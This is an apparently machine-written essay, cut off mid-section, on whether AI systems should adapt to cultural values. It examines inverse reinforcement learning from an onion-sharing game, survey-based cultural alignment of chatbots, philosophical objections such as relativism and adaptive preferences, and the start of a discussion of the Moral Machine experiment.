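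The researchers made the connection between onions and money by hand, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds. They replaced "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" with "I have the resource", then carried over the learned values. Both agents got a reward of 1 for having money themselves. For the other party having money, the Latino agent got 0.27 and the White agent 0.08, so it is unsurprising that the Latino agent donated more.

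No participant played the donation game, so the agents' behaviour in it also can't be compared with people's. Oliveira and colleagues recommend running the game with people, and acknowledge that a mismatch would mean the AI was "culturally misaligned". The new kitchens have the same problem, because participants played only in the original one.

### Why behaviour does not fix a value

What people do depends on what they want and on how well they pursue it. A simplified calculation with the study's totals shows why the two are hard to separate.

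Of the 2,958 onion deliveries, 476 ended at the bridge, or about 16%. When there are only two options, the choice rule above becomes

P(share) = 1/(1 + exp(−b·d))

Here d is how much more the player values sharing the onion than cooking it, and b is how reliably the player acts on that difference (it equals 1/σ). For the probability to be 16%, b·d must be about −1.65. The data determine this product but neither of its factors, so all of the following fit equally well:

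| b | d | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.65 | Players would rather not share, and act on this fairly reliably |
| 0.5 | −3.3 | They are twice as averse to sharing, but choose more carelessly |
| −1 | +1.65 | They like sharing, but tend to do the opposite of what they want |

Few people consistently act against their own wishes, as the last row assumes, but ordinary inattention could also hide a liking for sharing. Suppose players thought of the bridge for only one onion in five and otherwise headed for the pot out of habit. To reach 16% overall, they would have to share 80% of the time when they did think of it. With b = 1, this gives a d of about +1.4, so they would like sharing quite a lot. Some inattention is likely, since the players had 60 seconds in a game they had just learned.

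There is some evidence against this explanation. Participants who received no help in the second round had more practice by the third, yet they did not share more. If inexperience had been the main obstacle, their sharing should have risen. However, a minute with a selfish partner may have made them less willing to help, which would have offset any increase from practice.

The difference between b = 1 and b = 0.5 matters when someone compares two groups, even though the player would rather cook in both cases. Suppose two groups are equally averse to sharing, with d = −2, but b is 1 for the first and 0.7 for the second, perhaps because the second group plays fewer video games. The first group would share 12% of its onions and the second 20%. An observer who assumed that both were equally reliable would conclude that the second group was more altruistic, when it only made more mistakes. Other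 parts of the recordings, such as how directly people walk to the stove, could help measure carelessness, but only if people are as careless about sharing as they are about walking.

Some of the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning remains even when the observer knows exactly how rational people are. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), no amount of data on behaviour in one environment can remove it without further assumptions. Rawat and Rust point out that one can always set the reward for an action to the logarithm of how often people take it. That reward function fits the behaviour perfectly but doesn't explain it. It may also give wrong predictions when the environment changes, which is a problem for an agent that has to work in new kitchens. Observing people in a second, sufficiently different environment can resolve this kind of ambiguity.

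More observation does not help when the observer doesn't know how rational people are. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general form of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They use "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's wants into actions, including all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The planner p takes the reward function R and produces π, the person's behaviour in every possible situation, so p(R) = π. An observer sees π and has to work out both p and R.

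Their first result is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward function and produce the observed behaviour regardless. They also show that a reward function R and its opposite, −R, fit the behaviour equally well. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats every reward as a penalty and every penalty as a reward, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Applying −p to −R reverses the sign twice and gives the original behaviour. A person who wants something and pursues it well therefore behaves exactly like a person who wants the opposite but works just as effectively against it. The table's first and last rows are an example.

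Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By this standard, one of the simplest explanations is that the person wants nothing and just behaves that way. Another is that the person wants, at each moment, to do exactly what they are doing. A believable account of a human being would be longer because it would have to include many biases and their strengths, so a preference for simplicity would favour the useless explanations. The argument that believable accounts are longer is informal, and the result depends on using a reasonable programming language, but nobody has an obvious way to avoid this problem.

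They illustrate the problem with a poker player called Alice, who has very good cards and calls rather than folds, although her opponent Bob is acting as if his cards were even better. If Alice expects to win because of the odds, calling suggests that she wants the money. But if Bob's confidence has convinced her that she will lose, it suggests that she wants to flatter him by letting him win. The same move can therefore express opposite aims, depending on what she believes.

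The players' beliefs could matter in the soup game too. A player who suspected the other chef was a bot had little reason to help it, however generous they were towards people. Oliveira and colleagues measured only behaviour and list the lack of information about beliefs and intentions as a limitation.

Even if the predictions are right, the ambiguity matters because an assistant also has to decide how to help. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the result, compares the ambiguity to that between two scientific theories that always make the same predictions. No data will ever separate them, and either will do for making predictions. But a helpful assistant would leave players' onions alone if they dislike sharing, and remind them about the bridge if they like sharing but keep forgetting. The recordings of past play do not show which the players would want.

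### The assumptions that settle the choice

People constantly infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and compare the problem of inferring what people want to the gap Hume described between facts and norms. The gap here comes earlier, however, because the claim that a player likes sharing is still descriptive.

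Oliveira and colleagues obtained a definite answer because their method also makes assumptions that exclude most of the alternatives in advance. The standard choice rule requires σ to be positive, which rules out players who act against their own wishes. This is surely reasonable, but it comes from general knowledge about people, not from the recordings. Fixing the amount of noise is more of a convention. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) explains that rescaling the rewards and the noise together does not change the predicted behaviour. Rawat and Rust add that the formula's assumption about randomness is restrictive and is attractive mainly because it makes the calculations much easier.

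The researchers also decided what the method could count as a motive when they selected the 18 numbers. The list includes whether the other chef has an onion. It doesn't include the other chef's score, or whether the player is following the instruction to deliver as many soups as possible. Participants received the same pay whatever they scored, so a player who kept every onion gained no money by it. That player may have been selfish, or equally, conscientious about the task. With these inputs, the method could not represent conscientiousness as a separate motive.

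Leaving things out can lead to similar errors in studies of how people spend their day. Someone who stays at home because they have to look after a child may appear to like being there (*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*). Another common assumption is that people don't change how they act while the program observes them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) criticises earlier methods for this, because people may still be learning the task. The soup agents learned only from the first round, when the players had just finished the tutorial.

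Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers assumed that professional tennis players want to win. This let them infer from the direction of serves what the players believed about their chances. The researchers in the soup study instead had to assume beliefs in order to infer values. The tennis assumption is easy to defend because a professional match has a fairly obvious aim, unlike an online game with a bridge that players are free to use or ignore.

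Researchers could improve the planner's assumptions by building in common biases that psychologists have measured. They could also ask players why they kept their onions, as Liscio and colleagues did with written reasons in the Dutch energy consultation. This would help, but it assumes that people mostly know their reasons and report them honestly. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes methods that start from a list of named values and learn how much weight each agent gives to them, which makes the result easier for people to check. These methods have so far been tried only on simulated firefighters and drivers.

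Skalse and Abate argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that no model of human choice will ever be completely right, except perhaps in very narrow settings, so it is important to know how much error the method can tolerate. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that very mild errors in the assumed model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. They also point out that this matters less when the aim is only to imitate someone, because a false reward function can still produce the right behaviour. The soup agents are fairly convincing as imitators of average play in one kitchen, but the claim that they learned what the players value needs much more support.

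Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour, and other work suggesting that basic intuitions about rationality also vary between cultures. An engineer who decides which of a group's actions express its values and which are mistakes will probably rely on the intuitions of their own culture. The values inferred by a method that is supposed to adapt to different cultures may then reflect the engineer's culture as well as the players'.

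### From a group average to a culture's value

Even if the agents had recovered each player's values correctly, the average for each group would not necessarily be a value of Latino or White culture. Oliveira and colleagues define culture as the values, norms and behaviours that a social group shares. Two groups can have different averages even if the members of each group share little.

The two groups in the study overlapped heavily. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, an earlier preprint by Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023), reports a difference of 0.40 standard deviations between the group averages, a figure missing from the journal version. If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen Latino participant would have shared more than a randomly chosen White participant about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The 61% figure is only a rough guide, because the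 scores cannot have followed bell curves. The standard deviations (0.28 and 0.21) are larger than the averages, and participants could not share fewer than zero onions.

Figures like these are typical when many people do nothing and a minority do a lot. For example, they would fit a Latino group in which 58% never shared and the rest shared a little over half an onion per soup, and a White group in which 69% never shared. Most members of both groups would then have behaved identically, and the agent called "Latino" would behave like hardly any of the people it learned from.

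The preprint also reports that gender, age, ethnicity and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variance in altruistic behaviour, a figure that is also missing from the journal version. Knowing a player's ethnicity was therefore of little use in predicting whether that player would share. But one minute of play is a noisy measure, so the groups may differ more in their lasting dispositions than 8% suggests.

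Both versions of the paper report that men were about 10% more altruistic than women in the first round, twice the difference between the ethnic groups. The researchers could have used the same method to train a "male" agent and a "female" agent, and the male one would presumably have donated more money. Nobody would call its reward function the male value system. People would first look for other explanations, such as how often men and women play video games.

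Cultures pass on values, and the team had earlier research to support its prediction, so there is fair reason to take the cultural explanation seriously. But families and schools also teach boys and girls different things, so this does not really set ethnicity apart from gender. The ethnic categories are also very broad. In the study, "Latino" covers anyone born in Latin America or with ancestors from there, so it includes people from many countries with different traditions.

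The gender difference also affects the comparison between the groups, because 78% of the White participants were women, compared with 52% of the Latino participants. Oliveira and colleagues report that the Latino participants still shared significantly more after adjusting for gender, but the agents learned from the uncorrected recordings. If the gender effect is twice the ethnic effect and the two add up, roughly a third of the difference between the groups would come from their different proportions of men and women. Some of what the "Latino" agent learned may therefore be due to the larger share of men in its training data.

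A value should also hold across situations, but sharing in this game doubled after one round with a helpful partner. This is perhaps because many players value returning favours, which they had no chance to show in the first round. Oliveira and colleagues mention a similar case from East Africa, where Maasai men played a trust game differently when the experimenter presented it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. An agent trained on either version alone would have learned something misleading about the Maasai.

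A better test of whether a group shares a value would also ask what its members expect of each other. The researchers could have asked participants whether most people like them would share, and whether they would think badly of someone who didn't. They could also have shown participants the agent trained on their group and asked if they endorsed its behaviour. Without such evidence, using the agent outside the game would be hard to justify. If a bank gave Latino customers an assistant with the 0.27 setting, the assistant would give away their money more readily because other people labelled Latino had shared more onions in a game. A customer could reasonably regard that as stereotyping, even if the average were correct.

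### The comparison with a child

Oliveira and colleagues argue that a universal code of values for AI is hard to construct because cultures differ, and that an AI system should learn from the people around it, as a child does. Andrew Meltzoff, a psychologist on the team, told the University of Washington that children's values are "more 'caught' than 'taught'". The team drew on earlier research at the university in which 19-month-olds from Latino and Asian households were more prone to altruism than other children. In the preprint, the team claimed that an AI agent should acquire a community's "moral, ethical, and cultural codes". The journal version is worded more cautiously and refers mostly to values and behaviours.

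The comparison has some merit. Any agent that can share will have some level of generosity, and if designers don't adapt that level to the users, they will have to choose it themselves. Children also apply what they have seen to new situations, which is what the team wanted the agents to do. An agent that keeps learning could also follow a culture as it changes.

However, the agents had much less to learn from than a child, who sees the same people in thousands of situations and hears them explain, praise and complain. The agents had only a few thousand onion deliveries from a single minute of each person's play. More recent experiments give agents richer feedback. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026), agents based on small language models took part in a series of encounters and received a social reputation score, which they could use to revise their idea of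 the local norms. Nearly all the models came closer to the correct norms for France and China than to those for Japan and New Zealand. Whether such a system can learn a culture may therefore depend on the culture.

Parents also tend to want more for their children than an average level of kindness. If altruism is a virtue, it is odd to train an agent to be less altruistic because its users belong to a group that shared fewer onions in the game. A relativist might answer that the right amount of altruism depends on the culture. A less controversial answer is that expectations differ, and a gift that is welcome in one place may embarrass people in another. This could justify adapting an agent's generosity to local custom, but that would first require finding out what people expect, which the game did not measure.

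The most important difference is that children learn to criticise what they see. They ask why a rule exists and protest when adults break it, and some grow up to reject the prejudices of their parents. They can do this partly because they learn general ideas, such as fairness, and notice when the behaviour around them falls short. The soup agents had no such ability. Their training treated any difference between an agent's behaviour and its group's as an error, so it would have pushed an agent that shared more than its group back towards the average.

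Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that children pick up racial bias from watching adults and that an AI system could do the same. They suggest adding filters that check what the system learns and does, and that block discrimination or anything else that violates the law or the society's principles. This is sensible, but as Kim and colleagues argued about filtered training data, someone has to state and defend the principles behind the filters. Here, that person would have to defend them to the community itself, including members who disagree.

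## Chatbots adjusted to national survey answers

Surveys ask people about their values directly, which avoids some of the guesswork of inferring values from how people play a game. Since 1981, the World Values Survey has asked people in more than 90 countries about religion, family, work and politics. Most of its questions are multiple-choice, so researchers can also put them to a chatbot and compare its answers with those from a particular country. If the answers differ, researchers can try to bring the chatbot's closer to the country's, which they call cultural alignment.

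Cultural alignment assumes that a chatbot's survey answers reveal something stable about it, but several experiments have cast doubt on this. It also assumes that a country's common opinions are a good guide to what a chatbot should tell people there, which is an ethical claim and needs an ethical defence.

### Comparing a chatbot with a country

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, ten survey questions. These included how important God is in the respondent's life and whether abortion is ever justifiable. People in 107 countries had answered the same questions.

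The comparison used a map devised by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. A statistical method reduces a country's average answers to two numbers that set its position on the map. One measures whether its people give priority to economic and physical security or to self-expression, which includes tolerance of diversity and concern for the environment. The other measures how traditional or secular they are. The same calculation places a chatbot on the map, and its distance from a country measures how much their answers differ.

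All five models' answers were closest to those of the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe, and farthest from those of African and Islamic countries. Tao and colleagues then told the models to answer as an average person from a named country. In the later models, this brought the answers closer to the national survey answers for 71 to 81% of countries, as Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) report in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect in models that anyone can download, although the answers still matched some countries poorly even after software optimised the prompt.

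An average hides how much people disagree, so newer studies often compare the full spread of answers. A common measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one would have to move the answers along the scale to turn one spread into the other. On a scale from 1 to 10 it is

W = (1/9) Σ |F(k) − G(k)|

where the sum runs from k = 1 to 9, F(k) is the share of people who answer k or lower, and G(k) is the same share for the chatbot. A perfect match gives 0 and the greatest possible difference gives 1.

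If the chatbot gives only one answer, W is the average gap between that answer and the answers people gave. The median answer therefore scores best, and on a yes-or-no question that is the majority's answer. One answer can never match a divided country perfectly, and a developer who optimises the score will push the chatbot towards the majority.

### Prompts and further training

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared ways of prompting four large models with 101 questions from the World Values Survey. They tested 13 combinations of country and language, such as Egypt in Arabic and Kenya in English. The models received each question in the country's language, either alone or with one of three additions. For Egypt, these were the statement "I am from Egypt", an instruction to answer as if from Egypt, and a request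 to predict how someone from Egypt would answer.

The table shows how much closer each prompt brought a model's answers to the human answers, compared with a prompt in English that named no country. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and a negative number means the model's answers moved further away.

| Model | Language only | "I am from…" | Answer as if from… | Predict someone's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
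| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models. It reduced GPT-5.4's distance by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Some of the remaining distance is unavoidable because people within a country disagree and the model gave one answer. Using the country's language alone helped only Gemini, and only slightly. Czolgowski and Iyasele, however, report a modest benefit from language in an earlier comparison across 64 countries.

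The improvement was greatest for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and on questions about religion. It was small or absent for Britain, Canada and the United States, and on questions about trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 predicted much more institutional trust in India than people there reported, and did not predict the high level reported in China. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that the models can draw on a coarse picture of some cultures. Such a picture may improve the average score and still be a stereotype. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports the opposite fault, with models' answers for different countries bunched together near the middle of the scale.

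Czolgowski and Iyasele divided survey respondents from China, Slovakia and the United States into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education. For each group, they asked three models 100 times how important God is in the life of such a person, on a scale from 1 to 10. In the survey, 37% of American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education answered 10. Bielik, a Polish model, answered 5 for this group about 90% of the time.

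The five groups that Bielik matched worst were all American. The researchers trained it on 1,180 examples of these groups' most common answers to questions unrelated to religion. Its distance from the five groups on the question about God then fell by an average of 16.8%, so the training carried over to a new subject. But its distance from the Chinese groups rose by an average of 50.2%, and the five worst-matched groups were now all older Chinese people. A Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, got worse even at representing the Chinese groups that the researchers had trained it on.

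Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that the training raised Bielik's answers for everyone, which suited religious Americans but misrepresented secular Chinese. The result comes from one question and three countries, so it may not be typical. It is still a good reason to check each group separately, because the average change across the groups outside the training was too small to be statistically significant.

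### How stable the measurements are

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five leading models on 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an answer's full text instead of its number. Neither change affects the meaning of a question, but the models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data, a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

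Khan and colleagues also tested an earlier report that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. The report's questions had forced the model to choose. When the researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o picked it every time.

They also instructed the models to answer as people from particular countries. The models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another, or 1.94 times with optimised prompts. By this measure, Germans would be a better guide to opinion in Nigeria than a model told to answer as a Nigerian. These results are compatible with those of Wedgwood and colleagues, who tested only whether naming a country improves the match, not whether the match becomes good. The comparison may slightly exaggerate the models' errors, because national figures average out the differences between individuals and a model's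 single answer does not.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the map study with twelve models. For each model and question, they measured how much the model's answers varied when they repeated or reworded the question, and compared this with how much the models differed from one another. In 49 of 117 cases (42%), the model's own answers varied more than the models differed. This may be partly because the models tend to agree. The effect of tone is more telling. Changing the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries.

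All ten models that could be placed on the map nevertheless fell in its self-expression half, including four from China. The general lean towards Western values is therefore well supported, at least for questions in English, but a model's exact position means little. The other two models could not be placed because one refused to answer questions on homosexuality and abortion, and the other, a model for Arabic speakers, refused to answer on national pride. Such questions are among those that distinguish cultures most clearly.

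### Nationality and other traits

Even a stable measurement would be useful for this purpose only if nationality were a good guide to people's values. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared ten models' answers to 47 European Social Survey questions with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. They did not ask the models to represent anyone, so the study shows whose views the models' ordinary answers resemble.

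On average, the models agreed most with Swedes and least with Bulgarians. A person's country explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in how well individuals matched a model, depending on the model. Fifteen social traits, including education, income, religion and age, together explained about as much. The national differences hardly shrank when the researchers adjusted for these traits, so nationality is not just a stand-in for them. Country and traits combined explained at most 42.8% of the variation.

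The models' answers were closer to those of people who were richer, better educated and less religious. A chatbot's answers may therefore be closer to a Bulgarian professor's than to a Swedish labourer's. For most models, country explained much less on the 21 questions that measure Schwartz's basic values. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions on broader topics may partly capture a country's political climate and media.

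Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, found large differences within Asian cultures too. They collected the views of more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. On their measure, the average difference between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306, compared with 0.354 between cultures. They also tested whether people's answers to a questionnaire about their general values predicted which of two values they would put first in a concrete situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One reason is that priorities depend on the subject. Participants tended to put conformity above self-direction in matters of law and social justice, but self-direction far above conformity in personal life choices.

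### Reasons to adapt

Many people think a society is entitled to run its own affairs. If a company in California decides how a chatbot talks to Jordanians about marriage or old age, Jordanians have had no say in it. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) asks why machine learning researchers should have the authority to define other people's values, and she wants affected communities to interpret their own values.

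This is a strong argument for giving Jordanians control over the chatbot, but a weaker one for matching it to their survey answers. Someone who told an interviewer how important God is in her life did not ask a company to act on her answer. Schmer-Galunder also doubts that values are quantities one can extract from answers or behaviour. She cites the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's account of Balinese cockfights, where men bet large sums at what look like foolish odds. The bets make sense as displays of loyalty and status, but an observer who recorded only the money would miss this. The poor predictions from questionnaires in the study by Yao and colleagues give her doubt some support.

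Another argument is that spreading one region's outlook everywhere is harmful. Schmer-Galunder compares AI to the scientific forestry of eighteenth-century Germany, which replaced mixed woodland with rows of timber trees. Yields rose at first, but the loss of undergrowth and wildlife eventually damaged the soil, and the forests began to die. The analogy does not prove that chatbots are making people's values more uniform, which would require studies of users over time. It does count against the idea that developers can avoid the problem by leaving a model alone, because unadjusted models already lean towards Western views. However, a chatbot that repeats each country's average opinion would still spread a single outlook within each country.

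The most practical argument for adapting chatbots is that it makes them more useful. A woman in Cairo who wants to turn down a marriage proposal without offending her parents needs advice that accounts for how they are likely to react. To help her refuse, the chatbot needs to know what people around her believe, but it does not have to share those beliefs. Encouragingly, Wedgwood and colleagues found that most of the models were better at predicting other people's answers than at answering as if they were those people.

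### Whether each culture is right for its members

The fact that moral views differ between cultures does not show that each culture's views are right for its own members, so this simpler defence of adaptation fails. People have also disagreed about what causes disease, and some of them were wrong. Some moral disagreements may rest on factual ones, like the dispute over the polluting factory that Tzeng and Dignum describe.

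The philosopher Bernard Williams identified a further problem in *Morality* (1972). He considered a popular form of relativism that runs roughly as follows:

1. "Right" can only mean "right for a given society".
2. Therefore it is wrong for people in one society to condemn or interfere with the values of another.

The word "wrong" in the conclusion applies to every society, but the premise rules out any such universal standard. If the premise were true, a society whose values included converting its neighbours would be right, by its own standards, to interfere. A relativist of this kind therefore cannot tell an American company that it has a duty to respect Jordanian values, and can say at most that American or Jordanian morality requires it to.

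Williams later defended a more limited relativism, under which people need not judge a way of life that is no longer a real option for them, such as that of a Bronze Age chief. He did not think this applied between present-day societies that deal with one another, so it would not cover a company that sells a chatbot in Jordan. The philosopher David Wong defends a more robust relativism in *Natural Moralities* (2006). He argues that several moralities can be true, but that human nature and the need for cooperation rule out many others. This would allow a chatbot to adapt within limits, though someone would have to work out those limits.

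Defenders of adaptation can appeal to tolerance or respect for persons as principles that hold everywhere, so they do not need relativism. This seems the better course, but it raises a difficulty for them. If the reason to adapt is respect for persons, it also applies to people who disagree with their own society, who may need that respect most.

### Dissenters

Susan Moller Okin raised the problem of dissenters in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997). She argued that special rights for minority cultures in liberal countries tend to protect what happens in the home, where many cultures give men power over women, and that the leaders who speak for these groups are often older men. She wanted governments to consult the groups' women as well, especially the younger ones.

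A national survey is better than a council of elders in this respect because researchers interview women individually. Problems arise when researchers turn the answers into a single target. In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models more sensitive to Sri Lankan values, which Western-oriented systems often mishandle. They asked 205 volunteers about 51 possible values and kept the 40 that more than half endorsed. They then produced about 150,000 short scenarios from Sri Lankan news, each with an explanation of how it supports one of the 40 values.

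The training worked well for some models. One improved from 61% to 86% on a test of judgments about these values, and from 49% to 80% in Sinhala, the country's most widely spoken language. Another model got worse. But the training data would have omitted a value that 48% of the volunteers endorsed. Sampling error alone could put such a value on either side of the threshold, since the margin of error for 205 people is about seven percentage points even in a random sample. The scenarios also contain no cases where values conflict or where people support a value only on certain conditions. Tamil speakers took part in the survey, but the training data exist only in Sinhala and English. Muthugala and colleagues acknowledge all these limits except the effect of sampling error at the threshold.

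Some critics reply that Okin judged other cultures by Western standards and underestimated the women in them, many of whom want to reinterpret their traditions rather than leave them. This is a fair warning against treating every traditional woman as a victim. It also strengthens the case for including dissenters, since a chatbot that presents one version of a tradition as the only one will leave out the people trying to reform it.

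A more practical reply is that dissenters can tell the chatbot what they think, and it can adapt to them. That helps people who already know what they think. But a girl whose family wants her to leave school may not know that many people in her country would take her side, and a chatbot that repeated the majority view would not tell her.

### Preferences shaped by limited options

Even a unanimous survey could mislead if people have adjusted their answers to bad circumstances. The title of the philosopher Jon Elster's book on the subject, *Sour Grapes* (1983), refers to the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox would presumably like them again if he could reach them. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, and he distinguishes it from deliberately deciding to want only what one can have, because the fox doesn't notice his change of mind.

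In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen describes a 1944 survey that asked widows and widowers near Calcutta about their health, a year after the Bengal famine. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in India. The widows had apparently learned to expect little. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a south Indian village who did not regard their water supply as unhealthy until a government programme encouraged them to think about it.

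Survey questions about the roles of men and women raise the same doubt. Women who agree that a university education matters more for boys may be expressing a conviction, or they may have adjusted their views because they never had a realistic chance to study. In the second case, a chatbot that learned to agree with them would present this view to their daughters as a value of their culture, when it is a result of the restriction. Schwartz observed that people usually give more importance to values they can easily pursue, which suggests that such adjustment is common, and it surely happens in rich countries too.

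The danger is that outsiders will dismiss any preference they dislike as adaptive. The philosopher Serene Khader argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that people in poor conditions often know they are accepting a bad bargain, and accept it because the alternatives are worse. Accepting it does not mean they have lost the ability to judge for themselves.

A person's bad circumstances are a reason not to treat their survey answer as an endorsement, but they do not show what the person would want in better ones. A chatbot can tell a young woman about scholarships and her legal rights without telling her to leave home. Nussbaum likewise wants governments to guarantee people real opportunities and then let them decide whether to use them.

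### A floor of human rights

Many people who accept both the case for adaptation and these objections propose a compromise: a chatbot may follow local values as long as it respects basic human rights, regardless of survey results. It could give different advice in different countries about greetings, modest dress or how often to visit one's parents, but it would not help anyone arrange a forced marriage, even where most people approved.

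Critics object that the floor is the product of a particular culture. In 1947, while the United Nations was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the American Anthropological Association warned that the document might express only the values of Western Europe and America. When the General Assembly adopted the Declaration in 1948, no country voted against it, but eight abstained, including Saudi Arabia, which objected to the right to change one's religion. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote.

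There are good replies to the objection that human rights are merely Western. Where an idea comes from does not settle whether it is correct, as people accept for algebra. The drafters of the Universal Declaration also included Peng-chun Chang from China, Charles Malik from Lebanon and Hansa Mehta from India, who helped to change "all men" to "all human beings" in the first article. The philosopher Charles Taylor has argued that people can agree on rights while disagreeing about the reasons for them, so a Buddhist and a Kantian may both oppose torture. And those who defend adaptation in the name of self-determination also rely on a human right, which appears in the first article of both United Nations covenants of 1966, so the objection would apply to their argument too.

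The objection is stronger when it concerns exactly what the floor should cover. Governments widely agree about slavery and torture, at least in principle, but they still disagree about whether human rights protect abortion or same-sex relationships. Survey answers also differ most on these subjects, and some chatbots refuse to answer questions about them. A company that decides whether the floor covers them is making a moral decision of its own, which it should admit and defend rather than hide behind the word "universal". But the difficulty of these cases is not a good reason to give up the prohibition of forced marriage.

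### A country split 55 to 45

Most disputed questions lie above the floor, and on these the chatbot still has to deal with a divided population. Suppose 55% of a country's people think adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, and 45% think they do not. A thousand people, split the same way, ask a chatbot about it.

If the chatbot always gives the majority's answer, it tells all 1,000 people that they have this duty, and 550 of them already agree. If one in ten of the other 450 then adopts the majority's view, 45 people change their minds and support for the duty rises to 59.5%. The next survey would record the increase as the country's own opinion, which would strengthen the case for a chatbot that follows the survey to keep giving the majority's answer.

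If the chatbot samples its answers in proportion, it says "yes" to about 550 people and "no" to about 450. The Wasserstein distance from the population is zero, a perfect match by that measure. Sampling also avoids the drift, because about 25 people change their minds in each direction. But the chance that the chatbot agrees with any given user is 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45, or 50.5%, which is lower than before. Someone who asks twice has a 49.5% chance of getting contradictory answers. Sampling is also technically difficult. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite research in which models that could accurately describe a group's spread of opinion often failed to reproduce it in their individual answers.

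The third method sets out both views, the reasons people give for them, and the share of people who hold each. Everyone then learns that the country is divided, instead of receiving a verdict that depends on chance. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of politically acceptable opinions. The developer must decide which opinions are reasonable enough to include, and the order and wording can still favour one side. Yao and colleagues add that datasets built for this purpose often give little evidence about which communities hold the views they contain.

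When the chatbot describes a country's views, it should report the share of respondents who gave each answer. Johnson (2026) argues in *Measuring the Machine* that AI evaluations should also show distributions of values instead of single verdicts. Sampling answers is useful when a researcher wants to simulate a thousand respondents, but it would mislead a reader who sees only one answer. Reporting only the majority answer would be worse, because it would hide the views of 45% of the population.

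Setting out both views is usually best when a chatbot gives advice. A man who asks whether he must give up his job to look after his mother needs to know the arguments, what the law requires and what other care is available. It also helps him to know the majority view, since his relatives may well share it and blame him if he refuses, although that view does not settle what he ought to do.

Action is different because the system has to do one thing or another. Suppose a bank's assistant can set aside part of a customer's pay for her parents' care. Following the majority would set aside money from many customers who recognise no such duty. Sampling would do this to a random 55% of customers, and no customer could reasonably accept chance as the explanation. Nothing scarce is being divided here, which is when a lottery can be fair. The assistant should ask the customer and leave the money alone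 until she answers. Following the majority is acceptable for harmless conventions that are easy to reverse, such as whether to address a new customer by her first name.

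## Self-driving cars and kidneys: turning public choices into rules

A chatbot can describe both sides of a dispute, but a car about to crash will hit one person or another, and a donated kidney can go to only one patient. Whoever writes the rule for such cases also decides for everyone who would have chosen differently. Some researchers have therefore asked large numbers of people what they would choose, hoping to find rules the public could accept.

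### Forty million decisions about crashes

The best-known attempt is the Moral Machine, an online game that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in June 2016. Players see a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and choose whom it will kill. In one dilemma, the car can stay on course and kill three elderly people who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. According to the paper's manuscript version, more than 2.3 million people took part, an average of about 17 decisions each.

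The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number, age, sex, fitness and social status of the people at risk and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The software drew most of the dilemmas from about 26 million possible combinations, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each factor separately. For age, the effect was

ΔP = P(young spared) − P(elderly spared) = 0.49

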